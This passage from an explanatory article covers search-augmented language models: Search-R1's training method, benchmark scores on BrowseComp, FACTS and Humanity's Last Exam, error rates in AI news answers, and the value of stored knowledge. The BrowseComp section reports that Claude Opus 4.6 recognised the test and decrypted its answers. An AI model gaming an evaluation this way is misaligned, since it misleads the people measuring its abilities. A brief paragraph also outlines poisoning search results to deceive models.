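where the second term discourages the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. Nobody shows the model a good query. It learns to search well only because some queries lead to correct answers more often than others. *ReSearch* (2025), a similar project, also gave its models no worked examples of reasoning to copy.

The text of each attempt mixes tokens that the model wrote with passages from the search engine. Leaving out a limit on the size of each update, training maximises

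(1 / Σ Iₜ) Σ Iₜ Aₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the question, yₜ is token t, and Aₜ estimates how much better than expected the attempt turned out. Iₜ is 1 for tokens that the model wrote and 0 for retrieved ones. Suppose an attempt has 100 written tokens and 500 retrieved ones. Without Iₜ, five-sixths of the terms would train the model to produce passages that it never has to write. Limited-memory language models leave looked-up text out of training for a different reason, which is to keep the facts out of the weights.

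The table gives average scores for the version with 7 billion parameters:

| Method | Three single-step tests | Four multi-step tests | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search, no further training | 22.7% | 14.6% | 18.1% |
| No search, reinforcement learning | 34.6% | 22.4% | 27.6% |
| Plain RAG, no further training | 44.2% | 20.0% | 30.4% |
| Search-R1, trained on retrieved text too | 44.9% | 26.5% | 34.3% |
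| Search-R1 | 52.5% | 36.1% | 43.1% |

Search-R1 beat plain RAG by 8 points on single-step questions and by 16 on multi-step ones, where repeated searches should help most. Leaving the retrieved text out of training accounted for most of its lead. The comparison slightly favours Search-R1, because its model was trained on thousands of questions from two of the seven benchmarks and the RAG model was not. The second row shows that this training helps even without search. A model trained to answer from one fixed search would have been a fairer baseline. The gain was smaller with 3-billion-parameter models, where the best version of Search-R1 scored 33.6% and plain RAG scored 27.0%.

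Search-R1 searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia instead of the live web, which is faster and gives the same results every time. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues tested whether skills learned offline carry over to the live web. They had an agent write research questions about a collection of documents, then added web pages that a model would be likely to search for. Training on these simulated searches raised a model's accuracy on the live web from 27.5% to 38.2%, while training on the live web raised it to 35.4%. The simulated searches cost about $18, compared with more than $4,500 for live ones. This suggests that a model can learn how to search from a fixed collection, even if it later needs the live web to find recent facts.

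### How well do search agents do in 2026?

BrowseComp is the search benchmark that AI companies report most often. According to LLM Reference's *BrowseComp* page, OpenAI released it in April 2025 with 1,266 questions, whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Scores have risen quickly:

- In November 2025, the best system listed on Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp* scored 68.9%.
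- In June 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team of agents, according to a table compiled by R&D World (2026) from company documents.
- In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gave 91.5% for that model, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The test has 1,266 questions, so the differences between the September scores are too small to mean much. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that the answers have also leaked onto the web in papers, blog posts and discussions of code, where a searching model can come across them by accident. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can find things on the web, but the model may not always have found them in the intended way.

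BrowseComp scores also don't show how much search adds to what a model already knows. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested 15 models in December 2025 on 2,104 closed-book questions and 1,884 search questions. The closed-book questions had answers in Wikipedia, but five open models had all failed them. The search questions concerned rare subjects or took several steps, and every model used the same search engine. The table shows five of the models:

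| Model | Closed-book: correct | Closed-book: no answer given | With search: correct | With search: correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 83.8% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 1.9% | 63.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 13.3% | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 14.0% | 73.2% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% | 87.5% |

The leading scores have since risen slightly. In March 2026, Doroshenko (2026) reported in *AI Benchmark Digest* that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 78.9% closed-book and 85.6% with search.

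The two sets contain different questions, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure the benefit of search. Cheng and colleagues reported one comparison on the same questions. On a group of two-step questions, earlier Gemini models scored 30% without search and 38% with it. This gain is much smaller than GPT-4's on FreshQA, probably because FreshQA asks about facts that change and these questions don't.

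On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, tools raised GPT-5.5's score from 41.4% to 52.2% and Mythos 5's from 59.0% to 64.5%, according to R&D World's table from June 2026. The table doesn't list the tools, so some of the gain may come from running code rather than web access. Many of the questions also test reasoning more than factual knowledge.

Search benchmarks also depend partly on schemas. Cheng and colleagues used Google's Knowledge Graph, a large knowledge base, to write roughly two-thirds of their search questions, so their results are better evidence about relations that a knowledge base already contains than about other relations.

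### Wrong answers and bad sources

Search reduces errors but leaves many. In the FACTS test of 15 models, between 10% and 33% of the answers given with search were wrong, depending on the model. The reward in Search-R1 suggests one reason a cited page may not support an answer. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a model that ignores the passages and answers correctly from memory gets full credit.

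News is a harder test because the facts are recent and the source matters. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists judged more than 3,000 answers, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*. The German broadcaster DW reports in its summary of the study that they found problems in 45% of the answers.

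That figure covers problems with sources as well as false statements. A BBC/EBU toolkit published alongside the study lists several kinds of source problem, including invented links, unverifiable claims about sources, and crediting the wrong publisher for a news agency's story. A reader can't confirm an answer from such a citation, even if the answer is true. The broadcasters have an interest in how assistants use their work, though they published their criteria. The study tested assistants from 2025, so its results may not hold for current ones.

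Even a modest error rate would affect many people. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* cites a 2025 survey in which 7% of people who read news online, and 15% of those under 25, got news from AI assistants.

Deliberate deception is a separate risk, since anyone can publish a false page. Models often abandon correct answers when everything they retrieve is wrong. To exploit this on the live web, an attacker would have to get false pages ranked highly and keep accurate ones out of the results, which should be difficult for well-known facts. It is probably easier for obscure facts, because a search may find only one or two pages and the model has little stored knowledge to compare them with.

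### Does a model that can search still need stored knowledge?

Stored knowledge can save a model a search. To answer one FACTS question, a model must find which film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first. A model that has stored the creator's name, David Chase, can search for his films straight away, while another model has to look him up first. The extra search takes time but needn't change the answer. Stored knowledge can also lead to a wrong answer if the model has stored the wrong name and doesn't check it.

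The FACTS scores suggest that a model can do well with search without having stored many facts. GPT-5 mini answered only 16.0% of the closed-book questions correctly, compared with 63.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on the search questions, with 67.9% correct. Across all 15 models, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.5, and it falls to about 0.3 without Gemini 3 Pro. But closed-book scores are an imperfect measure of what a model has stored, because some models decline to answer many questions. GPT-5 mini declined two-thirds of the closed-book questions and got about half of the rest right.

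Results from FreshQA suggest the opposite. With five search results in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 70.6% and GPT-3.5 scored 56.0%. GPT-4 had more stored knowledge, but it was also better at reading and reasoning, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the gap.

Stored knowledge should be most useful for detecting false search results, but only if the model gives it enough weight relative to the page's content. Comparing several independent pages can also reveal errors, even when the model has no stored knowledge of the subject.

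To test directly how stored knowledge affects search, researchers could take two copies of the same model and train only one on a set of invented facts. They would then give both copies the same questions that depend on those facts and the same search tool, with some false pages among the results. Because the copies start with the same skills, differences in their queries and errors would mostly come from stored knowledge. A third copy, trained on unrelated invented facts, would show whether the extra training had any other effect.
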